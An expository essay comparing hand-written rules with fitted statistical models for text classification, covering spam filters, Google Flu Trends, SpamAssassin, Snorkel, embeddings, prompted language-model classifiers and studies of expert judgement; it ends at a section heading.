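Spammers also adapt to filters. Anyone with Outlook 2000 could send it test messages, find that ",000", "!!" and "$" together triggered a rule, and write "five thousand dollars" instead. A fixed rule keeps missing the new wording until someone changes it, while a model can learn the wording when it is retrained on messages that users report.

But retraining lets spammers choose some of the training examples. Suppose *meeting* occurs in 100 of 1,000 legitimate messages and in 5 of 1,000 spam messages. Naive Bayes then treats the word as strong evidence of legitimate mail, because it is 20 times as common there. A spammer sends 100 messages containing the word, and users correctly report them all as spam. The word now occurs in 105 of 1,100 spam messages, or 9.5 per cent, against 10 per cent of legitimate messages, so after retraining it is almost useless as evidence.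 The same 100 messages could also weaken 200 other ordinary words if each message included them all. The labels are correct, so checking them for errors would not reveal the attack.

### Old cases that a new version gets wrong

A retrained filter can make fewer errors overall and still fail on messages that the old version handled. If the old version misclassifies 200 of 10,000 messages and the new one misclassifies 150, all 150 could be messages that the old version got right. The people affected would notice these new mistakes more than the 200 that had been fixed.

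A mail filter fitted each month only to the previous month's messages will lose the patterns it learned from fake tax refund messages before the next tax season. Companies usually prevent this by requiring every new version to get a fixed set of old cases right. Digital did something similar when it tested XCON in 1979. Six experts checked the program's work on 50 orders in groups of ten. McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected the faults after each group, and the program redid the failed orders along with the next group. It made 12 mistakes in all, and the experts spent eight hours on the first order.

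### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends kept using a fitted model while the relation between its inputs and the outcome changed. The program used the number of people who searched for certain terms to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the true figures about two weeks late, and Google wanted an estimate for the current week.

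To build Google Flu Trends, engineers searched through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms will match by chance or because they follow the seasons. Searches about high school basketball, for example, rose and fell with the flu, and the engineers removed such terms by hand. The program then missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which did not come in winter. Google revised the model that year and kept the new version until 2013.

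The new version overestimated flu instead. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) report in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In the 2012–13 season they reached more than double the CDC's figure.

Google's engineers blamed news coverage, which they thought had made healthy people search for information about flu. Lazer and colleagues doubted this because earlier scares about bird flu and swine flu had not caused errors this large. The estimate for the first week of 2012, a year before the heavy coverage, was already 65 per cent too high. Few people noticed, because flu was rare that winter and the error was small in absolute terms.

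They thought changes to the search engine were a likelier cause. In 2011 Google began to suggest additional search terms, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as a cough. Someone who looked up a fever might then search for flu treatments because Google had suggested it. Searches for flu treatments closely followed the program's errors. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because Google never published the 45 search terms the model used, so nobody outside the company could rerun it.

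In 2013 the engineers reduced the effect of spikes in news coverage and refitted the model with a penalty on large weights. The new estimates averaged about 12 per cent lower than the old ones. They were still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and their peak for the season was about 30 per cent above the CDC's.

The table gives the average size of the error, in percentage points of doctor visits, for Google's estimate and two alternatives. One alternative uses only the CDC's old reports and the time of year. The other also uses Google's estimate and its recent errors.

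| Period | Google's estimate | Old CDC reports and season | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2013 update | 0.486 | 0.311 | 0.232 |
| First 30 weeks after it | 0.211 | 0.233 | 0.085 |

Before the update, a forecast from old reports beat a model that used search terms chosen from 50 million candidates. Afterwards the two were about equal. A forecast combining them did best in both periods, so the searches carried information that the old reports lacked. Its advantage in the 30 weeks after the update could have been due to chance, but across ten regions of the country it was statistically significant.

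The combined forecast improved mainly because Google's errors persisted. If an estimate was too high one week, the estimate two weeks later was probably too high as well, and by then the CDC's figure for the first week was available to show the error. The CDC's figures gave Google correct labels, free but two weeks late, which its program did not use. It could have used them without Google knowing why the searches had changed.

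### A law that changes overnight

A rule is easier to update than a model when people know in advance what will change. Suppose a government raises the pension age for women from 60 to 65. Someone can update the rule by replacing one number. But a model fitted to past claims has thousands of examples of women who qualified at 61 and none of women refused at that age because they were too young. It will keep approving such claims until it is refitted to enough new ones, which someone must decide without the model.

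Updating a rule by changing a number works only if the number appears in one place. Bench-Capon and Coenen discuss a British pension for people who had reached pension age by 5 July 1948. An expert handling these claims might, as a shortcut, accept men over 108 and women over 103. But each of those ages is the pension age plus the years since 1948, so someone has to change them every July. Bench-Capon and Coenen therefore recommend writing one rule for each provision of the law, so that when a section is amended, the person updating the system knows which rule to edit.

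They considered upkeep the greatest barrier to practical use of rule-based programs in law, because existing knowledge can become useless overnight. Governments announce changes to tax law well ahead so that companies have time to update their payroll programs, which contain far less knowledge than a lawyer has.

Their example was a program for injury claims by employees of British Coal. The company expected 10 to 20 court judgments in its own cases each year, five more from other employers, up to 20 new regulations, 10 technical instructions and 10 to 15 decisions on its own policy. Another 30 changes would come from elsewhere, for example when doctors accepted that a substance causes dermatitis or a firm of solicitors began to sue sooner. The total was up to 100 changes a year, or about two a week.

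About 70 of these arrive as written documents, which a person can turn into rules on the day they take effect. There is no such document when a firm of solicitors becomes less patient. A clerk would have to notice the change in the claims, but a model refitted to those claims might reflect it even if nobody had noticed.

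## Can written rules and fitted models be combined?

An expert can enter a new pension age at once but could hardly guess a weight for *dlrs*. In several kinds of system, people therefore supply what they know in advance and an algorithm fits the rest.

### Hand-made variables for junk mail

The smallest change to the Carnegie Group pilot is to keep the written patterns but compute the weights from labelled examples instead of setting them by hand. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, did this with naive Bayes. They started with the words in each message and added about 35 phrases, such as "FREE!" and "be over 21". They also added about 20 other properties, most of which they thought of in one short meeting, such as whether the sender had an .edu address, whether the message had an attachment and whether it arrived at night.

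A program ranked all these variables together and kept the 500 most informative, so it could drop a hand-written phrase that proved useless. The filter could also use evidence too weak for a rule. For example, junk mail tends to have more characters like "$" and "!" in its subject lines, but no cut-off separates it reliably from ordinary mail.

Sahami and colleagues fitted the filter to 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones. It blocked a message only if the computed probability of junk was above 99.9 per cent. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of mistakes:

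| Input variables | Junk let through (of 175) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| words | 10 | 5 |
| words and phrases | 10 | 4 |
| words, phrases and other properties | 3 | 0 |

The phrases prevented one mistake and the other properties prevented eleven, probably because the phrases mostly consist of words the model already had, while the time of arrival and the sender's address are not in the text at all. The test was small, though, and the messages came from folders that users had already tidied. In a more realistic trial on a week of one user's mail, the filter caught 36 of 45 junk messages and blocked 3 of 177 legitimate ones, including a junk message that somebody had forwarded as an example of spam.

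### How SpamAssassin sets its scores

SpamAssassin, a free mail filter, applies the same idea to hundreds of written rules. Each rule has a score, and by default the filter marks a message as spam if the scores of the rules it matches add up to 5 or more. Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file* gives 2.577 points to the greeting "Dear Friend" and 3.247 to a mention of millions of dollars, if the filter also uses online lookups and a learned word filter. A message that contains both gets 5.824 points and counts as spam. If it passed only through mail servers that the recipient trusts, it loses 1 point and falls below the threshold.

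In Apache SpamAssassin, people write the rules, but a program computes most of the scores. Version 3.2.0 had 590 fitted scores and 70 that developers had fixed, according to *The SpamAssassin Challenge*. For a major release, according to Apache SpamAssassin, about seven volunteers sorted roughly a million of their own messages by hand and recorded which rules matched each one. The program fitted the scores to nine tenths of the messages and tested them on the rest.

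The project has used two methods to fit its scores. The first, a genetic algorithm, starts with many sets of scores, keeps those that make the fewest mistakes, and repeatedly combines and alters them. This took several hours on a fast computer. Stern (2004), in *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, replaced it with a program that took about 15 seconds. The program adds a constant to a weighted sum, turns the result into a probability with the same formula as logistic regression, and adjusts the weights after each message. It then converts each weight into a score by multiplying it by −5 and dividing by the constant. With a constant of −2, for example, a weight of 1 becomes a score of 2.5.

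Stern's program is close to logistic regression, but by default it minimises the squared difference between the probability and the label instead of the log loss, so it learns slowly from confident mistakes. If it gives a legitimate message a 99 per cent probability of being spam, that message changes the weights only about a hundredth as much as it would under log loss. While preparing version 3.3.0, the developers found that this method "acted up" and went back to the genetic algorithm.

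Both methods fit all the scores at once, which matters because rules overlap. The rule HK_NAME_DRUGS, for example, scores 4.299 when online lookups and the word filter are both off, but 0.001 when only the lookups are on. Presumably the lookups catch most of the same messages. Someone setting scores by hand would have to find such overlaps among hundreds of rules.

The developers also limit what the program may do.

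- A rule written to detect spam cannot get a negative score.
- No fitted score should be above 5, so that a single rule cannot condemn a message.
- A rule that matches less than 0.01 per cent of messages scores zero, because there are too few cases to estimate its score.

The limit on negative scores protects the filter from spammers, who would otherwise trigger rules with negative scores on purpose to lower their totals. A program that only minimises mistakes on old mail cannot account for this tactic.

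Apache SpamAssassin has to refit its scores often because mail changes over time. Spam changes faster than legitimate mail, so one version of its script *generate-new-scores* uses spam from the last two months but legitimate mail from the last seven years. The script also leaves out one volunteer's legitimate mail because that mail seemed to contain a lot of spam. The refitting now runs every night and needs a steady supply of labeled mail. *Masscheck Rescore Failure Analysis and Proposed Fix*, by Hardin, one of the developers, describes a run in April 2026 that stopped because volunteers had supplied 66,682 legitimate messages, below the minimum of 100,000. The failure also kept corrections to the written rules from being published.

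The Apache SpamAssassin project compares its current rules and scores with those of version 3.3.0, from 2010, on mail that it did not use for fitting. The table gives the results from *stats-set1*, which comes with version 4.0.2 from August 2025, and from the project's records of another, undated run.

| Run | Rules and scores | Spam caught | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| with version 4.0.2 | current | 86.6% | 2.9% |
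| with version 4.0.2 | version 3.3.0 | 36.8% | 2.1% |
| undated | current | 82.7% | 0.65% |
| undated | version 3.3.0 | 50.1% | 0.43% |

The old version misses far more spam, but its rules and scores both differ from the new version's, so we can't tell from this comparison what refitting alone would achieve. Both runs blocked much more legitimate mail than the target of one message in 2,500 stated in the score file. Some of that mail may have been spam that volunteers had wrongly sorted as legitimate.

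### Rules that supply the labels

SpamAssassin's volunteers still have to sort mail by hand, whereas Snorkel, a system developed at Stanford, uses written rules to produce the labels. In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) call such a rule a labelling function. It examines a case and outputs true, false or nothing. Their main example is finding sentences in medical papers that report a chemical causing a disease. One function looks for the word *causes* between the two names and outputs true if the chemical comes first, false if the disease does, and nothing if the word is missing. Other functions look up the pair in a database or use the output of a weak classifier.

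The functions often contradict one another, and there are no labelled examples to show which are reliable. Snorkel estimates their accuracy from how often they agree. The arithmetic is simplest for three functions that always give an answer, make their errors independently, and are equally accurate on true and false cases. If a function is right with probability a, call 2a − 1 its edge, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect function. Two functions then agree in this share of cases:

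(1 + edge of one × edge of the other) / 2

Suppose functions A and B agree on 74 per cent of cases, A and C on 66 per cent, and B and C on 62 per cent. The products of their edges are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's edge:

0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

A's edge is therefore 0.8, so A is right 90 per cent of the time. The same method gives 80 per cent for B and 70 per cent for C. It also relies on the functions doing better than chance, because three functions that were wrong 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time would agree with each other just as often.

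Snorkel combines many functions, which often give no answer, by fitting a probability model to the table of their outputs and weighting each output by the function's estimated accuracy. Suppose functions A, B and C are 90, 80 and 70 per cent accurate, and true and false cases are equally common. If A outputs true while B and C output false, the odds of true are 9 × 1/4 × 3/7 = 0.96, or a probability of 49 per cent. A simple majority vote would label the case false.

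Functions that duplicate one another can ruin these estimates. Ratner and colleagues describe ten functions, five of which always give identical answers and are right half the time. The other five are independent and right 99 per cent of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the identical functions are always right and the other five are right only half the time. This is a more damaging version of the double counting in naive Bayes. Snorkel therefore searches for correlated pairs and adds a term to the model for each. With 100 functions and 10,000 cases, fitting a term for all 4,950 pairs took about 45 minutes, while selecting the important pairs took 15 seconds.

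Finally, Snorkel trains an ordinary model on these uncertain labels. For a case with a 49 per cent probability of being true, the loss is 0.49 times the loss for true plus 0.51 times the loss for false. The model can use every word in the text, not only those in the functions. None of the 33 functions returned a label for "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", but a neural network trained on Snorkel's labels correctly classified it as a report of a side effect. The training data presumably included similar wording in sentences that some function covered. An expert can therefore write a few dozen conditions and let the model learn how to use the thousands of other words.

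Ratner and colleagues found that models trained this way performed, on average, within 3.6 per cent of those trained on large hand-labelled sets. In a study with subject experts, writing functions led to 45.5 per cent better performance than seven hours of labelling by hand. Weighting the functions made the labels 0.1 to 7.0 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote did, depending on the task. The gain was sometimes small because most cases had only one or two answers to weigh.

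Different people's rules are easy to combine in Snorkel because each rule is a function that works separately. Ngai and Yarowsky had thought it was hard to combine rules from different people. The study's participants wrote 125 functions for finding married couples in text. Together, these functions reached an F-measure of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best participant's own functions.

These results come from Snorkel's developers, and later researchers thought such tests were often too easy. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced harder tests, with more and rarer categories and subjects that need expertise. Even so, in many settings a model needed more than 1,000 hand-labelled examples to match one trained on labels from hand-written labelling functions. Labelling that many by hand takes about 17 hours at a minute each, so the method saves little if anyone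 can label the cases but a lot if the work requires a radiologist.

The functions no longer have to be hand-written patterns. *SALUS* (2026) uses the output of several AI agents as evidence to look for wrong answers in test collections for programs that turn questions into database queries. On 298 tasks that people had checked, functions based on different kinds of evidence had an average correlation of only 0.081, which is close to the independence that the method needs. Removing any one kind of evidence lowered the F-measure by at most 0.044.

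### A linear model on learned variables

People can also leave the choice of input variables to a neural network. A network fitted to a large amount of text can convert a document into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. Logistic regression then uses these numbers instead of words as its input variables.

"Fed lifts borrowing costs" shares no words with "The central bank raised its main interest rate", so a bag-of-words model trained only on the second sentence would have no evidence about the first. Their embeddings would probably be close, so a labelled example of either would help a model classify both. An embedding can also reflect word order, so it may distinguish a director's interest in a firm from an interest rate.

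The number of weights falls too. The standard-size version of the language model BERT produces 768 numbers per document, so logistic regression has 769 weights to fit, compared with 9,963 for Joachims's vocabulary. By Cover's rule of two random examples per weight, perfect separation stops being likely by chance above about 1,500 examples, compared with about 20,000 for the vocabulary. L2 regularisation suits these inputs because a single number in an embedding usually has no clear meaning, so there is little reason to prefer it to a blend of several.

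One embedding can serve many categories. A system for ninety categories needs ninety sets of 769 weights, and adding a category does not change the network. But these weights are harder to interpret than the weights for *prime* and *dlrs*. If the organisation switches to a newer network, it has to refit every category, because the new network's numbers do not correspond to the old one's.

Fine-tuning also adjusts the network's weights on the labelled examples. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (2025) compared twelve methods on 22 collections of texts, covering topics and sentiment. It recommends large language models when the best results are needed and there are enough resources to run them, and RoBERTa, a smaller fine-tuned network, for nearly the best results with fewer resources. For applications with limited resources, it recommends logistic regression and support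 vector machines.

### Paying for labels or paying per request

A large language model can also classify a text from a prompt, a written request that may include a few examples. This avoids most of the labelling but makes each decision more expensive. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared prompted models with three fine-tuned networks. The table gives accuracy and estimated cost per million requests for two of the paper's collections, including IMDB, a set of film reviews to sort into favourable and unfavourable.

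| Model | IMDB accuracy | IMDB cost | Other collection: accuracy | Other collection: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 93.4% | $25 | 94.5% | $8 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 94.8% | $33 | 93.7% | $7 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 96.1% | $843 | 87.0% | $192 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 96.2% | $1,538 | 90.5% | $387 |
| Claude 4.5, no examples | 96.5% | $1,175 | 91.8% | $327 |
| Claude 4.5, with examples | 96.5% | $2,120 | 94.5% | $600 |

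Examples in the prompt hardly changed the results on film reviews but added about three points on the other collection. One likely reason is that most people know what a favourable review is, while the boundaries between other categories can depend on the habits of whoever labelled them. Reuters's shipping category was an extreme case.

On IMDB, Claude 4.5 without examples classifies about 16,000 more reviews per million correctly than RoBERTa and costs about $1,140 more, or 7 cents per extra correct answer. But RoBERTa needs labelled reviews for training, and IMDB supplies 25,000 of them. An organisation that had to label that many itself, at a minute each and $20 an hour, would spend about $8,300. RoBERTa's lower running costs would make up for this only after about seven million requests, so a company that classifies a few thousand texts a year would save money by prompting. OpenAI and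 Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the accuracy figures for prompting are probably out of date.

### Policies in ordinary language

A prompt can contain a whole set of written rules. In October 2025 OpenAI released two models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights, built to apply such rules. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a user supplies a policy and a text, and the model produces a decision and its reasoning. A gaming forum might write a policy about posts that discuss cheating, and a review site might write one about fake reviews.

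The policy is part of the input, so someone can change it without refitting the model. To keep recipes out of the Wheat category, an editor would add a sentence saying that recipes do not count, instead of changing all five clauses, and would not have to list synonyms. A conventional classifier is trained only on texts that people labelled according to the policy, so a new policy requires new labels and retraining.

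The model can apply a sentence about recipes only because it was earlier fitted on a vast scale. OpenAI first fitted the general gpt-oss models, then trained them further to apply policies. It had developed the method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it rewarded for matching the judgements of human experts. The table gives the scores from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

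| Model | Right on every policy | F-measure, 2022 moderation set | F-measure, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before the extra training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

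The scores in the first column are low partly because a text counts as correct only if the model's decisions match the experts' labels under all the policies supplied. A model that was right 93 per cent of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would score 48 per cent. The extra training raised the larger model's score in this column by 14 points, so the result is not due to the policy text alone. On the other two tests, the 20-billion-weight model did as well as the larger one or slightly better.

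OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better than these models, and that training one may be worth the effort for more complex risks. It also says the models need too much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform. For some subjects, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only the texts they select to Safety Reasoner. If a small classifier passed on 5 per cent of texts, Safety Reasoner would have far less to check, but it could not catch harmful texts that the classifier had missed. Even with such measures, safety reasoning has used as much as 16 per cent of total computing power in some recent launches.

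### What has to be redone when a category changes

The methods differ in how much of the work falls to people when an organisation redefines a category.

| Method | Who chooses the input variables | What sets the weights | Work after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written patterns with fitted weights | people | an algorithm, sometimes within limits that people set | write patterns, label new examples, refit |
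| Written rules that supply labels | people for the rules, an algorithm for the final model | an algorithm, from the rules' output | edit the rules, relabel the archive by program, refit |
| Linear model on embeddings | a network fitted earlier to other text | an algorithm, from labelled examples | label new examples, refit a few hundred weights |
| Written policy in a prompt | a network fitted earlier to other text | the same earlier fitting | edit the policy |

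Fitting weights to hand-written patterns keeps the number of variables small enough for people to manage. SpamAssassin 3.2.0 had 660 rules, and someone had to write each one. The other methods let the final model use thousands of variables that no one has to list.

Editing a policy takes the least work, but the editor cannot tell from the wording which decisions a new sentence will change. Someone still has to label a sample of texts under the new policy and compare the model's decisions with those labels. Snorkel's users also need hand-labelled texts, since Ratner and colleagues assume a small set for development and another for the final test.

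## Was the number of variables the main reason for the shift?

By 2012 researchers had nearly stopped building text systems from hand-written rules alone, but companies had not. In *Rule-based Information Extraction is Dead! Long Live Rule-based Information Extraction Systems!*, Chiticariu, Li and Reiss (2013) sorted 177 conference papers from 2003 to 2012 and 41 commercial products from 2013 by the method they used for entity extraction, the task of finding the names of people, companies, products and the like in text.

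| Method | Research papers | All vendors | Large vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rules only | 3.5% | 45% | 67% |
| rules and machine learning | 21% | 22% | 17% |
| machine learning only | 75% | 33% | 17% |

The large vendors were public companies and private ones with revenue above $100 million. There may have been only a few, since the percentages fit a group of six. Chiticariu, Li and Reiss all worked at IBM, which sold three of the products, and they judged products from analysts' reports and sales literature. The research figures probably understate the use of rules, because rules appeared in many papers under other names, such as "entity type constraints".

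Researchers and vendors worked on the same task and the same kind of text, so they faced vocabularies of similar size, yet researchers favoured machine learning and vendors favoured hand-written rules. Chiticariu and colleagues attributed this to how each group measured the benefits of a method and the work it required. Researchers scored their programs by precision and recall on standard labelled collections. A vendor's customer, however, might decide halfway through a project that it wanted full names without "Mr" or "Dr", which meant deleting a few rules in a rule-based system but retraining a machine-learned one. Researchers also tended to leave out the work that machine learning needs, such as collecting labels and choosing input variables.

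Rules suit names, as LEXIS-NEXIS found with its companies, so the survey is weaker evidence about categories such as acquisitions, where the evidence is spread over many words. It also covers the market before large language models, and that market has probably changed a great deal since.

### Speech and the case for numbers

The best evidence that the number of variables was decisive comes from speech recognition. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) describes the IBM group that he led from 1972. For each possible sentence, the group's program multiplied the probability that someone would say it by the probability that saying it would produce the recorded sounds. It then chose the sentence with the highest product.

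English has about 50 basic sounds, and each one changes with the sounds before and after it. A separate model for every sequence of three sounds would mean 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 models. This was too many to fit even from recordings, so the group used decision trees to put similar contexts together.

Word sequences were worse. The group's vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion sequences of three words, and most of them never occur in any archive. If the program gave such a sequence a probability of zero, it would always get the sentence wrong when somebody did say it. The group therefore mixed three estimates. Suppose *prices* never follows *lifts wheat* in the archive, follows *wheat* 20 per cent of the time, and makes up 0.1 per cent of all words. With mixing weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimate is

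0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0601

or about 6 per cent. The program chose the mixing weights from data too.

Nobody could have written these numbers by hand. A linguist in the group once offered to write a small grammar instead but never did. Text classification seems similar, because a flat list of rules becomes too long to write when many weak signs count together. The students who wrote noun phrase rules lost accuracy mainly on rare patterns.

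Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, extend the argument to images and conclude that experts alone are unlikely to succeed with such data. They think a black-and-white image of 16 × 16 pixels, for example, would need 2^256 logical statements. This overstates the problem, because 2^256 (about 10^77) is the number of possible images. Describing any one image takes only 256 yes-or-no statements, one per pixel, and a rule needs a clause for each possible image only in the worst case.

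### Exact constraints with many variables

Logic can handle very large numbers of variables if nothing about them is uncertain. A satisfiability solver, which searches for true-or-false values that make every clause in a list hold, can handle far more variables than a news collection has distinct words.

If a school has to fit 1,000 lessons into 40 periods and 50 rooms, one variable for each statement like "lesson 17 is in room 5 in period 3" makes two million variables. But when the solver sets that variable to true, it can immediately set 2,998 others to false, because lesson 17 can't also be in any of the 1,999 other combinations of room and period, and none of the 999 other lessons can be in room 5 in period 3.

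The word *battle* alone doesn't determine a news story's topic, as the report from Wimbledon showed. The labels are also noisy: if two stories contain the same words and the indexers put only one of them under Interest, no rule about words can agree with every label, and a solver would correctly report that none exists. An editor wants a rule that is right most of the time. Finding one is a different problem from finding a rule that matches every label, even with a vocabulary of twenty words.

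Doubtful rules also cause trouble when a program chains them together. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how Cyc, a large collection of hand-written common-sense rules, can infer that someone who sees their daughter take her first step is probably smiling. The premises include three that have exceptions: people love their children, the achievements of people we love make us happy, and happy people smile.

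If each premise holds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, an argument that needs six premises is sound 94 per cent of the time, but one that needs a hundred is sound only 37 per cent of the time. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. This calculation makes Cyc look less reliable than it is, since a conclusion can be true even if one argument for it fails, and Cyc also weighs arguments for and against. But a weighted sum doesn't need every input to be right, so if one word is misleading, the others can still outweigh it.

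Belle and Marcus give uncertainty as a separate reason for the difficulties of logic. They write that experts seldom have complete knowledge of a subject and that few statements about the world are true without exception. Both problems arise with any number of variables.

### Weighted sums with three variables

Experts usually don't predict well even when there are few variables, so weighted sums did not win only because there were too many variables for people. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collected studies in which people and formulas predicted the same outcomes from the same numbers. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

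| What they predicted | Variables | Average judge | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| professors' later ratings of graduate students | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| a value that experimenters gave to ellipses | 3 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |
| students' first-year grades (Illinois judges) | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| students' first-year grades (Oregon judges) | 10 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
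| a diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The equal-weights method involves no fitting. Someone decides which direction of each variable is favourable, rescales the variables to the same average and spread, and adds them up. It beat the average judge in every study. The 0.19 figure for the professors' ratings is uncertain because it comes from only 23 of the 111 students.

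Equal weights work because a sum is not very sensitive to the sizes of its weights, although it is far more sensitive to their signs. Suppose X and Y are two unrelated measurements on the same scale. The scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y themselves have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.93.

Fitted weights need enough examples to do better than equal weights. Dawes thought they could require 15 or 20 cases per variable. The study of first-year grades had 90 students and 10 variables, or nine cases per variable, and equal weights did better. Regression did better in the study of diagnoses, which had 861 patients and 11 variables, or about 78 cases per variable.

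The judges erred partly because they were inconsistent. Researchers fitted a linear model to each judge's own predictions and used it in the judge's place. In all five studies, the models did better on average than the judges. For the Illinois judges, the average correlation with the actual outcomes rose from 0.33 to 0.50. Yet models with random weights, with only the signs chosen sensibly, did about as well. The judges' sense of which variables mattered most therefore added little, and most of the gain came from applying the same weights to every case.

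Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to measure but bad at combining the measurements. In one study, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and rated the overall severity. The ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

Sometimes even a sum is unnecessary. In another study, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios per firm to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They got an average of 44.4 firms right. Linear models in other research got about 78 per cent right on the same task, equivalent to 47 firms. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone got 48 right, and a hand-written rule with one condition could have done the same.

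*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of many studies that compared formal methods with human judgement in predicting health and human behaviour. Formal methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, but they were substantially better in only 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

These experiments are weaker evidence against hand-written rules than they seem, because the judges decided case by case and wrote no rules. A written rule applies the same criteria to every case, so it would have avoided the inconsistency that made the judges much less accurate. The studies still show that weighted sums can be useful with three variables, and that an expert can choose the signs of the weights without fitting the model to data.

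### Computing and text

The vocabulary of a newspaper hardly changed between 1985 and 1995, so its size alone can't explain why researchers changed methods in those years. Computers became much faster over the same period.

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that cheaper computing was the main cause across seventy years of AI research. He writes that researchers tend to plan as if computing power were fixed, in which case adding their own knowledge to a program is the only way to improve it. This helps at first, but as computing gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it overtake the programs full of human knowledge. His examples include speech recognition, where statistical methods beat ones based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and computer vision, where learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

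Sutton also cites chess, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by searching enormous numbers of moves, and Sutton says learning played little part in it. Chess therefore supports his claim about computing, but not the narrower claim that models fitted to data beat rules.

Document sorting fits Sutton's account fairly well. In 1988 the Carnegie Group team decided against choosing phrases statistically, partly because of the computing required, and ten years later a personal computer could fit a category's weights in under a second. But fitting a few hundred weights to several thousand stories was not a huge calculation, so a lack of computing power alone probably didn't delay researchers for long. They also needed labeled stories in electronic form.

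Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, treat the growth of data as the most important factor. The Brown Corpus, an early collection of English text, had a million words. In 2006 Google released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web pages. Halevy and colleagues admit that the new collection was in some ways a step backwards, since it was unannotated and full of spelling and grammatical errors, but they think so much text was more useful than a neat theory. They point out that even an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages.

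Their argument is about unlabelled text that people produce for other purposes, so it only partly covers a classifier like the one for Interest, which needs labels from an indexer. It fits machine translation better, because the Canadian parliament published its proceedings in English and French. This gave Jelinek's group free translation examples, just as Reuters's labels were free to researchers.

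Some readers objected to the contrast between data and structure. One blogger, quoted by SmartData Collective, pointed out that Google owed its position to the link tag, a piece of structure that people put into web pages for machines to read. Google's search results did rely on links, which suggests that the useful data were often less raw than the slogan implies.

### Shared tests

Cheap text and fast computers help a method replace others only once people can see that it works better. In speech recognition, the American defence research agency ARPA began a project in 1971 in which several institutions built programs to recognise sentences from the same artificial grammar. According to Jelinek, the best was Dragon, a statistical system built by two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, while the others used templates and hand-written rules. Jelinek was hardly neutral, since he worked at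 IBM, which later hired both students.

The ARPA task was also easy. Its grammar had a perplexity of about 2, so guessing the next word was about as hard as choosing between two equally likely words. IBM's artificial grammar had a perplexity of 7, and the perplexity of ordinary speech is far higher. Success on the ARPA grammar was therefore weak evidence that a program could handle real dictation, which IBM took up around 1978.

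The IBM group met more resistance in translation. None of its members spoke French when the project began. When the group submitted its first results to a conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer replied that experts had recognised by 1950 that the statistical approach was mistaken, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." In 2009 Jelinek called the statistical approach "clearly dominant" in both speech recognition and translation, though he thought both problems were far from solved.

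In *Statistical Methods*, a lecture on thirty years of speech recognition, Ney (2009) lists comparative evaluations and data-driven methods among the lessons of the period, and rates the contribution of phonetics and linguistics as small. A common test lets people with no standing in a field show that their program is better than the experts'.

Shared tests also favour fitted models, because such tests require a fixed definition of the right answer and a supply of labelled examples that a model can learn from. The customers that Chiticariu and colleagues describe had neither. Shared tests could therefore explain much of the gap between researchers and vendors, which the number of variables cannot explain.

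### Thirty million rules

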